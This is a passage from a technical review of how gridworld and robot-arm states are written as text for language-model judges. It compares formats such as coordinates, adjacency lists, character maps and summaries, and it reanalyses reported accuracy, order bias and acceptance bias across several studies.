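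The agent's heading alone also made a difference. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B had to say where an object was relative to an agent, its direction words scored 77 out of 100 if the agent faced along the positive y axis, the usual "up" of a graph, and 38 if it faced the opposite way. This fits with work on the internals of similar models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used simple statistical models to read positions and headings from the internal activity of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Positions could be partly recovered, but headings hardly at all. The language models also scored near chance or below on the heading questions, so their internal activity may have contained little information about headings.

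Words such as "behind" cause errors even when nobody turns. When a target stood between the viewer and a reference object, many models in the GSU tests placed it "behind" the reference object, although it was in front from the viewer's position. For many of them, this was the main source of error in locating one object relative to another. GPT-4o scored 65.5 on that task, compared with 96 for locating objects relative to the viewer. A compass direction such as "south of the box" would avoid the ambiguity.

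The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has mostly overcome these problems. It solved all the navigation tasks, including harder versions with long paths and turns at odd angles. It scored 100 for locating objects relative to the viewer and 93 relative to another object. It did less well when a single question required it to follow agent-centred instructions, pick two structures out of one list of blocks and describe where they lay relative to each other, scoring 0.62 out of 1 for its direction words. A frontier judge can therefore probably handle a turning agent in a small grid, but a cluttered scene with several viewpoints is still a risk.

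### Lists of connected cells

An adjacency list names every pair of neighbouring cells that the agent can move between, such as (3,1)–(3,2). In the example grid, the pair (3,1)–(2,1) is missing, so the reader can tell that the agent cannot go up from (3,1). To find a route, the reader follows entries from one cell to the next: (3,1), (3,0), (2,0), (1,0), (1,1). This requires no geometry and would work just as well if the cells had names instead of coordinates.

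The reader now has to search the list, and has to check all of it to be sure that a connection is missing. An open grid of *n* by *n* cells has 2*n*(*n* − 1) connections. That is 40 for the 5×5 grid, or 36 with the wall, and 144 for a 9×9 grid without walls. In a prompt that Li and colleagues print, the entries are in no particular order and each connection appears only once, so the cell of interest may come first or second in its pair. An adjacency list doesn't define "right" either, so a judge that has to evaluate a direction word still needs the coordinate convention or the agent's new position.

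### JSON, matrices and padding

JSON is a common way for programs to exchange data as labelled values. In `{"agent": {"row": 3, "column": 1}}`, the labels show that the position is the agent's and which number is the row and which is the column. In a matrix, only a value's place indicates its meaning, so the reader has to know what each row and slot stands for.

Wong and colleagues compared such formats on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and, in their version, three disks. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. At the start, all the disks are on peg A, and the matrix looks like this:

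```
[[2, 1, 0], [-1, -1, -1], [-1, -1, -1]]
```

The −1 entries pad the empty places so that all the rows have the same length. Some models mistook −1 for a disk. Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) repeatedly tried to move a disk off the empty second peg. A gridworld renderer can cause the same mistake if it fills unseen cells with a 0 or a letter that looks like an object. It should leave such places out or label them "empty" or "not visible", whichever is true.

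The score in this test was the share of disks that ended up on the goal peg. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 when sentences described the pegs, 0.27 with a JSON-like dictionary and 0.22 with the matrix. DeepSeek-R1-14B, by contrast, scored higher with the dictionary (0.45) than with sentences (0.33), although that difference could be chance. The researchers suspect, based on the developers' documentation, that models with more training on code and structured output cope better with such formats, but they did not test this.

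Results on the GSU dataset suggest similar differences between models. In one task, models received a list of coloured blocks and had to describe the structure they formed. Without worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40 out of 100 on direction words when each value had a label, and 32 when each line gave only a colour and three numbers. Llama 3.2 11B Vision scored 25 with labels and 36 without them. The best format for one judge model may therefore not be the best for its replacement.

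### Mazes: connections beat drawings, for most models

Li and colleagues made 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9 and asked four models for the path from one corner to the opposite corner. They presented each maze either as an adjacency list or as a character grid, which they call "visual" although it is text. The table gives the share of 5×5 mazes solved without worked examples.

| Model | Plain prompt: adjacency list | Plain prompt: character grid | Step-by-step prompt: adjacency list | Step-by-step prompt: character grid |
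|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 34% | 86% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 16% | 74% | 30% |

Gemini with step-by-step instructions solved 78% of 6×6 mazes and 80% of 7×7 mazes from adjacency lists, compared with 28% and 16% from character grids. The abstract gives its results on the three smaller sizes as 80–86% with adjacency lists and 16–34% with character grids.

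The large advantage of adjacency lists appears only when the prompt asks for reasoning. With the plain prompt, Gemini did four times better with the character grid than with the adjacency list. An adjacency list seems to help a model that traces a route through it, but to be of little use to one that answers immediately. GPT-5-mini's results showed no clear difference between the formats under either prompt. Anyone comparing formats for a judge should therefore use the exact instructions the judge will get, because the better format can change with the prompt.

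An answer counted only if it matched the stored solution exactly, but the mazes had loops and more than one workable route, so some answers marked wrong may have been good paths. In the most common real failure, as in the example grid, models headed straight for the goal and ignored the walls.

Li and colleagues also asked true-or-false questions about distance, such as whether the top-left corner is closer to the centre of the maze than to the top-right corner. These questions are more like what a judge does. With adjacency lists, the four models' accuracy ranged from 51.1% to 79.1%, where guessing would give about 50%. Li and colleagues did not repeat the questions with the character grid, so the results don't show which format is better for comparing distances.

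In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) compared four formats for mazes 3, 5 and 7 cells wide: a list of coordinates, a description in words, a character map and a picture. The coordinate list includes every open cell, so any cell not on it is a wall. Each figure is the share of 150 mazes in which the model reached the goal by a legal path.

| Model | Coordinates | Words | Map | Picture |
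|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 9% | 14% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 53% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 18% | 2% | 17% |
| Mean | 34% | 27% | 15% | 7% |

Jiang and colleagues stand by the order of the means but not by a ranking for each model. They are right to be cautious, because GPT-4o's results with coordinates and with the map differ by a single maze. The picture column needs even more caution. Only GPT-4o's 0% is easy to interpret there, because DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B are text-only models and it is unclear what their scores for reading an image could mean.

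The character map may have done worse because of its size. Walls take up their own characters in these maps, so a 3 × 3 maze needs 7 × 7 = 49 characters, not counting line breaks. Only 17 of those positions are open (the nine cells and the eight passages between them), and the coordinate list includes only those 17.

Another of their tests shows how a judge might do with the coordinate list. The researchers asked models only which branch at a fork leads to the goal. The three models chose from four options and averaged 67% in the smallest mazes and about 40% in mazes 20 to 30 cells wide. In a small extra test, the reasoning model o3-mini could nearly always tell which neighbouring cells were open, even in a maze 20 cells wide, but its score on the fork question fell from 63% to 43% as the mazes grew. A judge may therefore read the area around the agent perfectly and still misjudge a move,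 because whether the move is good depends on the whole route.

*Navigating Mazes with Large Language Models* (Van Noesel, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft, covers more formats with fewer models. It tests eleven formats on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, measuring the share of the path that the model got right before its first mistake. A JSON adjacency list scored best overall. Both models did much better when they answered in absolute coordinates than in agent-centred directions, which hurt the weaker model more. This suggests asking a judge to work in map coordinates before it gives a verdict, even if the agent's actions are "turn left" and "forward".

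### An open grid: coordinates beat prose

A model has much less to work out when the grid has no walls. In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) placed an agent and a goal in an empty 5×5 grid and had Llama 3 models from 1B to 90B choose one move at a time. Martorell tested six formats. Two gave coordinates, as JSON or in chess notation (a letter and a number). Two drew the grid with symbols or words, and two described it in prose, by row or by column.

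Writing positions as coordinates worked best across model sizes. The 8B model reached the goal in 66% of trials with JSON coordinates and in 30% with a symbol map, its best result without coordinates. The gap narrowed in larger models. The 70B and 90B models exceeded 74% with every format, and the 90B model reached 98% with JSON.

This is an easy case for coordinates because, in an empty grid, a move is good if it brings either of the agent's coordinates closer to the goal's. The reader can therefore treat rows and columns separately. That method fails when a wall is in the way, as in the example grid. Martorell's result supports writing positions as coordinates, but it doesn't support leaving the reader to judge progress from them alone.

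The agents also had an advantage over a judge because their prompts included the earlier states and moves of the trial. A model that had misunderstood the axes could see where its first move took it and correct itself, but a judge that reads one transition gets at most one such clue.

Martorell then searched the 8B model for units, single components of its internal activity, that tracked the agent's position in all six formats, and found 448 for horizontal position, 258 for vertical position and 373 for whether the agent was at the edge of the grid. No unit tracked one particular cell in every format. Another 286 units tracked whether the chosen move would bring the agent closer to the goal, which is close to the question a judge has to answer.

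The model did not depend on these units. It reached the goal in 55% of trials with the 286 units switched off and in 62% with the position units switched off, compared with 59% for the intact model. Statistical models that could read the grid from the model's activity in one format mostly failed in another. The 8B model may have some format-independent representation of position, but most of what it uses seems tied to the format. Reading one format well is therefore weak evidence that a judge of this size will read another well.

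### When sentences beat coordinates

Wong and colleagues seem to contradict these results, since they found natural language the most robust choice across models. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, they used Messenger, a grid game in which the agent fetches a message and takes it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.58 with sentences, 0.44 with coordinates and 0.39 with a character map. Agents given coordinates often moved further from the goal.

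"Sentences" and "coordinates" are too broad as categories to have a fixed ranking, and most of the conflict is explained by what each text leaves the reader to work out. A Messenger sentence such as "queen 2 steps to your north" already gives the direction and distance, so coordinates could only add work. Martorell's prose described the rows or columns of a grid, so the reader had to find the agent and the goal before comparing their positions, and coordinates removed that first step. In a maze, the reader mainly needs to know where the agent can go, which a list of open cells or connections gives directly.

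The Messenger test is also weak evidence against coordinates. Its coordinate format kept the original sentences and put the number pairs above them, so it measured the effect of adding coordinates rather than replacing the sentences. For most models the difference was small, and even DeepSeek-R1-14B's drop from 0.58 to 0.44 was not statistically significant. The example prompt puts the row first without explaining the order, which may have caused some of the moves in the wrong direction.

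When the sentences also gave the agent's own position, DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.58 to 0.75, but the small LLaVA-Phi3 fell from 0.43 to 0.23. In the printed examples, the version with the agent's position also gives compass directions, while the plain version gives only distances. If the actual prompts differed in the same way, the directions may have helped DeepSeek-R1-14B more than the position did.

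### Summaries of earlier steps

If a judge needs the agent's history, the designer has to choose between the full record and a summary. Wong and colleagues compared a full history with a running summary of at most 25 tokens, which the acting model updated after every step. Both versions included the current observation.

On the Tower of Hanoi, summaries helped most models. DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.46 to 0.70 and Qwen3-VL-32B from 0.81 to 0.98. This makes sense because the best next move depends only on where the disks are now, so the earlier moves are a distraction. In Messenger, DeepSeek-R1-14B rose from 0.53 to 1.00, but several other models got slightly worse. In a door-opening task from BabyAI, Qwen3-VL-32B dropped from 0.80 to 0.40, but each version had only ten runs.

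Some of the bad summaries were so general that they left out distances or the results of recent actions. Others reported things that had not happened, such as picking up an object, and the agent then stopped, treating the task as finished. A judge that read such a claim would have no basis for rejecting it.

The researchers had a program write the summary directly from the simulator, to separate the benefit of a short text from the quality of the summariser. They called this an oracle summary and tested it on the Tower of Hanoi.

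| Model | Full history | Model's own summary | Oracle summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 (3.8B) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

When the two larger models wrote their own summaries, they lost about a third of the possible gain. The smallest model could not use even a perfect summary. It is better to have a program write the summary when it can extract the decisive events, such as the eligibility check before a refund. The list of events should come from the one-change test because most tasks, unlike the Tower of Hanoi, require some history.

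### Drawn maps and images

Some of the character map's problems disappear if the model draws the map itself. Wong and colleagues used Visualization-of-Thought, in which the model sketches the scene in characters before each move. On a BabyAI task of fetching an object, this raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 0.10 to 1.00 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 0.24 to 0.68. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 0.96 to 0.60 when it only had to walk up to an object, and weaker models often drew nonsense.

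When a program supplied a correct map of the fetching task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.16, no better than without any map. The researchers conclude that drawing helps because it makes the model work through the positions step by step, and add that a model may also read its own symbols more easily than someone else's. Their drawing prompt also asked for notes on the map and a short chain of reasoning, so drawing may not account for the whole gain. Either way, someone writing a renderer cannot expect the same gain from pasting in a finished map.

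Adding an image to the text gave no reliable benefit. With images, Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 0.65 to 0.47 on the Tower of Hanoi but rose from 0.30 to 0.60 on a BabyAI task with two instructions in sequence. Across 24 combinations of model and task, images raised the score in 10 and lowered it in 6, and most of the changes were too small to rule out chance.

### The example grid in words

For a small grid with few walls, these findings favour a short text with labelled coordinates:

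```
Rows count down from 0 at the top. Columns count right from 0 at the left.
Before: agent at row 3, column 1.
Action: move right.
After: agent at row 3, column 2.
Key at row 1, column 1. Wall at row 2, column 1.
All other cells are open. The grid has 5 rows and 5 columns.
```

The labels make the order of the numbers clear, and giving the position after the action guards against a wrong verdict if the judge still mixes up the axes. Without the last line, a judge cannot tell an open cell from one that the renderer left out. If the agent can turn, the text should give its heading as a map direction, such as "facing east". In a maze with many walls, the text should list connections instead of walls and include an instruction to trace the route before answering.

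No study has tested this exact text with a judge, and much of the evidence for it comes from models weaker than those now available. Sidhu and Hockenmaier's near-perfect results with Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that format may matter less for the best models on small grids. But they tested it with only one way of writing coordinates, so their results don't show how much its scores would drop with another.

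## What happens to verdicts in gridworlds

Unlike the format comparisons in the last section, a smaller group of studies had a language model use only text to judge what an agent did in a grid. Most date from 2024, and only one varied the text while keeping the transitions and models the same.

### Subgoals on a game map

In that study, Pignatelli and colleagues tested their method, CALM (Credit Assignment with Language Models), in KeyRoom, a MiniHack task with two rooms. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and walk to a goal in the second room. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so an untrained agent gets almost no feedback. In CALM, a judge evaluates each transition, and the agent gets extra reward whenever the judge classifies the step as completing a subgoal.

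The researchers collected 256 transitions from an agent that acted at random. They balanced the set so that about a third were key pickups, a third were door openings and a third were neither. The agent therefore achieved a subgoal in 171 transitions and not in the other 85.

The prompt gives the environment's name, the meaning of the map symbols, the task of winning the game, and the two subgoals. It then shows the map before and after the action, with the game's message line, and the judge answers true or false for each subgoal. The map is either the full game screen of 21 rows and 79 columns (1,659 cells) or a 9×9 crop around the agent (81 cells). When every row is printed at full width, with spaces to keep each cell a separate token, a cell and the one above it are 158 characters apart on the full screen and 18 in the crop.

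The judge can identify a key pickup from the message line, which names the key. To detect that a door has opened, it may have to find that a "+" on the first map is missing from the second. The symbol list is ambiguous here, because "|" can mean a wall or an open door. The printed prompts also don't define the "@" that marks the agent, though a model with knowledge of NetHack will identify it. In the paper's description, the second subgoal is to unlock the door, but in the printed prompt it is to open the door, and an unlocked door can still be shut.

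### A judge that always says yes

Pignatelli and colleagues concluded that most models were generally effective at recognising a completed subgoal, and that cropping the map helped. Their main score was F1, which combines the share of "yes" verdicts that are correct with the share of achieved subgoals that the judge finds:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* counts correct acceptances, *FP* false acceptances and *FN* false rejections. The formula omits correct rejections, so accepting too often lowers F1 only slightly when most cases are positive. A judge that accepted all 256 transitions would have 171 correct acceptances, 85 false ones and no false rejections, giving an F1 of 342/427, or 0.80. No model reached that score in the two main tests where the prompt supplied the subgoals.

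The paper compares the models with a random baseline of 0.33, which is consistent with guessing among three outcomes. But the counts only record whether a subgoal was achieved, and a coin flip would score about 0.57 on that question.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure here. It averages the share of achieved subgoals that the judge accepts and the share of other transitions that it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5. The paper does not report balanced accuracy or include the row for a judge that always answers yes. Both are new calculations from the paper's printed counts.

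| Model | F1, full screen | F1, crop | Balanced accuracy, full screen | Balanced accuracy, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Command R | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
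| Always "yes" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The claim that the judges work survives in a weaker form. Nearly all of them did better than chance, but none got above 0.75.

Cropping did not help every model. It raised F1 for five of the seven models, but it raised balanced accuracy for only four and lowered it for three. With the crop, Gemma 7B found 19 more achieved subgoals but also made 23 more false acceptances, so its F1 rose while its balanced accuracy fell. Llama 3 70B found 7 more achieved subgoals, but its false acceptances rose from 3 to 29. The changes of 0.03 for Mixtral and Llama 3 8B are too small to mean much. The clearest gain was for Gemma 2B, which had rejected every transition when given the full screen.

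F1 also hides how often Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted subgoals on the full screen when it had to propose its own. Its F1 was 0.66 with supplied subgoals and 0.82 with its own, which the paper describes as close to human performance, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.59. Mohammadi guards against this problem by comparing faulty runs with clean ones, and the equivalent for CALM is the acceptance rate on achieved subgoals minus the rate on everything else. With supplied subgoals, cropping the screen cut that difference for Llama 3 70B from 0.46 to 0.20.

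False acceptances would matter even more in training, where most transitions achieve nothing. Suppose 1 transition in 100 completes a subgoal. Out of 10,000 transitions, Llama 3 70B at its full-screen error rates would accept about 50 of the 100 that complete a subgoal and about 350 of the 9,900 that don't, so only about one reward in eight would be deserved. With the crop, it would accept about 54 correctly and 3,380 incorrectly, so about one reward in 64 would be deserved. Pignatelli and colleagues did not train an agent on the verdicts, so nobody knows how much these errors would harm training.

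### Spaces, the action and the crop

The appendix of the CALM study contains the most direct evidence that rendering affects a judge of grid actions. The researchers removed only the spaces between cells, so both texts contained the same facts. On the full screen, Llama 3 70B accepted 85 of the 171 achieved subgoals with the spaces and 15 without them. Its false acceptances fell from 3 to 0, so at least 73 of its 256 verdicts (29%) changed.

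Removing the spaces also reversed the effect of cropping on this model. Cropping the screen lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.60 with spaces, but raised it from 0.54 to 0.72 without them.

The tokenizer may have merged neighbouring cells, but that can't fully explain Llama 3 70B's drop, because Llama 3 8B uses the same tokenizer and lost much less, going from 83 correct acceptances to 66. Three of the seven models had higher balanced accuracy on the full screen without the spaces. It is also unclear from the counts whether Llama 3 70B misread the crowded map or defaulted to "false" when it was unsure.

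Adding the action to the prompt had similarly mixed effects. The main prompts left out the action, which can usually be inferred from the maps before and after the step. For Mixtral on the full screen, including it cut false acceptances from 38 to 16, raised balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.79, and raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.83, above the score for always answering yes. Llama 3 70B got worse, with correct acceptances falling from 85 to 51 and balanced accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64.

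The crop probably removed nothing the judge needed. The agent picks up a key where it stands and opens a door next to it, so both events happen well inside a 9×9 window. CALM therefore tested whether a smaller map is easier to read, and its results provide little evidence about judges that have to evaluate a route.

For such a judge, cropping can remove the fact that decides whether a move is good. In the 5×5 grid, a 3×3 crop around the agent shows the wall at (2,1) but not row 1, so the prompt would have to state the key's position separately. A second wall at (1,2), just outside the crop, would block the short way round on the right, so moving right would lengthen the walk to the key from 4 steps to 5. The crop looks the same with or without this second wall, but "right" is a good move only without it.

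### Counting visits to the goal

A judge can also misread a grid that has no map or walls. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as a cheap source of preferences between episodes in Darkroom, a 10×10 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay still, and it earns 1 point for every step at the goal. The judge sees the goal and two lists of visited positions, then picks the better episode. If both reach the goal, the one with more points wins. If neither does, the judge is advised to prefer the one that ends closer to the goal.

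The text contains all the information the judge needs for a correct verdict. A position is a pair of digits such as "59". The judge only has to count how often "59" appears, and the count is the same whether the 5 is the row or the column. Swapping the two also leaves distances unchanged. Any wrong verdict therefore comes from misreading the text.

Four Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, performed poorly, mainly because they miscounted visits to the goal. The paper gives no accuracy figures for them. In its one sample comparison, each episode lasts 100 steps, and the agent spends 68 steps at the goal in the first and 71 in the second. A judge that misses four visits in the second episode's list would pick the wrong episode. The prompt also calls for the decision directly, which discourages a model from counting step by step in its answer.

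With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 was right on all 100 randomly chosen pairs. A judge that errs on about 3% of pairs would still have a 5% chance of getting all 100 right. Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's success to tools. Their sample answer, from ChatGPT, contains a short Python program that counts the visits, but they do not say whether GPT-4.1 wrote such a program for every pair.

The experiment therefore changed both the model and the tools, and a stronger model might have counted correctly without Python. Separating their effects would require running GPT-4.1 without tools and a Qwen2.5 model with them. The experiment does show that a complete list of positions can still be a poor rendering for a judge that cannot count reliably. The section on reducing errors discusses tools as a remedy.

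### Preferences between maze runs

The order of the two episodes in a comparison can also influence the verdict. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to correct an agent that had learned the wrong goal. The agent was a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. Such an agent learns to run to the corner and keeps doing so when the cheese is elsewhere.

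The researchers paused training after two thirds of the planned steps and ran the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese. GPT-4 Turbo then compared 1,800 pairs of runs. The model received each maze as a matrix in which 1 was a wall, 0 an open cell, 2 the start and 10 the cheese, followed by the coordinates that the agent visited. The prompt specified that coordinates gave the row first and were counted from the top left.

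GPT-4 Turbo preferred the run shown second in 56% of cases and the run shown first in 43%. A judge that picks the same run in both orders chooses each position once, so consistent verdicts cannot produce this gap. If the percentages cover both orders, the order alone must have decided at least about 12% of the pairs.

The researchers asked the judge about every pair in both orders and averaged its answers. Averaging turns contradictory answers into a tie and keeps the judge's preference for the option shown second out of the training data, but it doesn't correct a pair that the judge gets wrong in both orders.

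The number of wrong labels is unknown because Nait El Barj and Sautory never compared the labels with ground truth. They trained a *reward model*, a small network that predicts the judge's preferences, and tested how well it matched GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, not whether those answers were correct. When the reward model predicted a preference for one run, it agreed with the judge at least 95% of the time, but it recovered only about half of the judge's clear preferences. Checking the labels against ground truth would have been easy. Since 46% of the runs reached the cheese within 50 steps, about half of all random pairs would have contained one success and one failure.

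They tested GPT-4 on 100 single runs, half of which reached the cheese. It judged correctly whether the agent had reached the cheese in 77% of the runs, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes itself, all of them needing three moves or fewer. They conclude that a model can supervise a task it cannot perform. That may be true, but this test is weak evidence for it. To judge a recorded run, the model only has to compare the last coordinates with those of the cell that contains 10. An error rate of 23% is high for such a lookup, and the test doesn't show whether the model could tell a useful detour from a wasted one.

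After training on the learned reward, the agent was better at finding cheese in new places than an agent trained only on the environment's reward. This was true for seven sizes of the region in which the training cheese could appear, and the two agents did about equally well for three others. But the learned reward came from mazes with the cheese in random places, which the comparison agent never encountered in training. Part of the gain may be due to the runs in those mazes and not to the quality of the verdicts. A reward model trained on the simulator's verdicts for the same 1,800 pairs would have shown how much.

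A reward model can also learn well from labels that include many mistakes, because it can average out errors that follow no pattern. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured this in gridworlds. In a world with one locked door, Llama 3 70B ranked 89% of state pairs correctly, and a model trained on such rankings reached 97%. Llama 3 8B was close to chance at 54%, and the model trained on its rankings reached only 55%.

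The way a system pays out reward affects the damage as well. Lin and colleagues give every state *s* a learned score σ(*s*) and reward a step by the change in score. Walking from state A to state B and back then earns

[σ(B) − σ(A)] + [σ(A) − σ(B)] = 0

so an agent cannot profit from going round in circles, even if the judge has scored B too highly. CALM pays for every subgoal that the judge reports and lacks this protection. If the judge wrongly accepts a step that the agent can repeat, the agent can collect the reward again and again.

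### Judges that never see the grid

Another way to avoid misread maps is to replace the map with a written summary. *Beyond Human Preferences* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this with LLM4PG, which uses fixed rules to turn a MiniGrid episode into a few plain sentences. For a task with a key and a locked door, the description includes whether the agent succeeded, how many steps it took and how often it dropped the key. The judge, Mixtral 8x7B or Qwen-max, reads two such descriptions and either picks the better one or rates them equal.

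This judge cannot confuse rows with columns or miscount a position, but the renderer keeps only three facts about what happened. If the criterion depends only on those facts, the text omits nothing the judge needs, though a short program could then make the comparison too. The language model's advantage is that a person can change the criterion in words. In one test, the researchers added a requirement that the agent drop the key exactly three times.

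With the learned reward, the agent in the key task settled on a successful policy after about 50,000 steps, less than half as many as it took with the environment's own reward. In the three-drops version, a method with an explicit penalty for missing the target performed nearly as well as LLM4PG. Shen and colleagues don't report how accurate the judge's preferences were, so the training curves are the only evidence that the judge worked well.

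*Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (Wang, 2024) reduced grid episodes to lists of consequences, without positions. In one world, the agent could reach the exit only by breaking ten vases or by killing a person. GPT-3.5 scored individual events from −10 to 10, giving a broken vase −3 and a killing −10. The ten vases therefore totaled −30, a worse score than the killing. But when GPT-3.5 compared the two complete lists, it preferred the broken vases.

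The scale caused the reversal because no event could score below −10, so a death could never outweigh more than three broken vases. The events and the model were the same in both cases, but the renderer divided the episode differently, which changed the question put to the model. A designer who plans to add up verdicts on single transitions should therefore check that the totals still rank whole episodes sensibly.

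### Rendering or model strength

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the choice of model matters. They had four models judge which of two consecutive states was closer to completing the task, using 1,000 pairs from each of three gridworlds. A program supplied the correct answers, and guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | No locked doors | One locked door | Two locked doors |
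|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

Changing the model moved a judge from near chance to almost perfect on the same task, so when two studies differ in both model and rendering, a gap of this size can't be attributed to the rendering. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 77% on maze runs and GPT-4 scored 98% on states with a locked door, but they answered different questions about different texts, and we cannot tell which difference mattered.

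LLM4PG and the maze study also did not compare their renderings with alternatives. Their results show that a pipeline with a particular text can train an agent, but not whether that text was better or worse than a map, a list of connections or a sentence. Only CALM isolates a rendering choice, and its test was narrow, with one human annotator, two easy subgoals and open models from 2024.

Those models are old, but small judges are still attractive for training because they are cheap to run. In *VAGEN* (2025), GPT-4.1 nano helps reward an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by checking whether the agent correctly describes the directions between player, boxes and targets. The problem also persists in larger models, at least for judges that read images. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that several of these judges changed their verdicts when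 the same MiniGrid evidence was presented in a different layout.

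## Judging robots from written coordinates and from camera images

A renderer can write the whole state of a small gridworld as a short list of whole numbers, but a robot's state is continuous and keeps changing between the renderer's samples. The gripper's position takes three coordinates, each with any number of decimal places, and a list of positions leaves out the contacts and forces that its grip on an object depends on. A simulator gives the renderer the true positions, but on a physical robot, software has to estimate them from cameras and other sensors, and the text can show a wrong estimate to four decimal places.

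### Two centimetres from a cup

Suppose a gripper stands 2 cm from the side of a cup and closes its fingers. If the cup's handle points towards the gripper, the fingers close around it and grip the cup; otherwise they close without touching the cup. The judge has to say whether the robot has gripped the cup. The text gives the positions, in metres, of the fingertips and of the nearest point on the cup's body, which differ only in the first coordinate.

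| Text after the fingers close | Apparent gap | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertips 0.4, cup 0.5 (really 0.44 and 0.46) | 10 cm | Reject, even if the robot holds the handle |
| Fingertips 0.4, cup 0.4 (really 0.41 and 0.43) | 0 cm | Accept, even if the fingers closed on air |
| Fingertips 0.44, cup 0.46 | 2 cm | Could be either |
| Fingertips 0.44, cup 0.46, both fingers touching the handle | 2 cm | Accept |

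The first two rows show the same gap at two places on the tabletop. When coordinates in metres are rounded to one decimal place, a 2 cm gap along one axis appears as 10 cm in a fifth of positions and as zero in the rest. Rounding to steps of size *h* can change a gap by almost *h*, so the steps should be much smaller than the shortest distance that matters to the verdict.

More digits make the gap in the third row accurate, but the text still fits both a grip and a miss. The missing fact is whether the gripper is touching the cup, which a simulator can report directly. A real gripper can often report how far apart its fingers stopped, which shows that something is between them but not that it is the cup. A better check is to have the robot lift its arm and then print the cup's height.

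Extra digits help only up to the accuracy of the position estimate. If the camera system locates the cup to within 1 cm, a measured gap of 2 cm could really be anywhere from 1 to 3 cm, and a printed "0.4613" suggests a precision that the system lacks. The text should give the error along with the number. The robot studies below did not test rounding, missing contact signals and estimation errors separately, so it is unknown how often each one misleads real judges.

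### Robot runs written as coordinates

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave such text to a small language model, GPT-4o-mini. Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, dates from 2024 and used the model to train simulated robot arms without the simulator's reward. The arms were trained on eight tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, opening a door, unlocking a door, opening a window, pulling a handle and reaching a position.

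The judge compared two ten-step segments at a time. For the button task, the text listed the positions of the robot's tool and the button at every step, plus the target position, for a total of 126 numbers per pair. The method asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. The maze study with GPT-4 Turbo had averaged conflicting answers into a tie. Tu and colleagues found that using ties harmed the learned reward.

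They report label accuracy for four of the tasks, measured against a program that compares the simulator's own rewards. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Task | Accuracy with the order check | Accuracy without it | Pairs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 72.3% | 63.1% | 36.7% |
| Open a door | 65.2% | 60.1% | 37.9% |
| Unlock a door | 71.7% | 66.3% | 34.1% |
| Pull a handle | 67.7% | 61.1% | 37.4% |

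The two accuracy columns come from separate training runs, so the check may not account for the whole difference. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half the pairs, and this one did so on more than a third. As in the maze study, the check does not catch consistent mistakes. If the 72.3% covers only the kept pairs, the judge preferred the wrong segment in both orders in about 18% of all button pairs.

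Many of the bad labels came early in training, when both segments were failures of similar quality. Tu and colleagues call this "query ambiguity". In a first test on the button task, without the order check or any other aid, accuracy averaged 58.2% and the arm never learned the task.

One pair printed in the paper shows why such comparisons are hard. Based on distances calculated from the printed coordinates, the tool in the first segment starts 0.36 units from the button and drifts to 0.39, while the tool in the second starts at 0.51 and moves in to 0.49. The tool is nearer the button throughout the first segment but makes progress toward it only in the second. The judge chose the second segment in both orders, so the pair passed the check. However, the judge also faulted the first tool for staying far from the button, though the second was farther away. The judge had to pick the segment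 that better achieved the goal, but the prompt didn't specify whether distance or progress should count.

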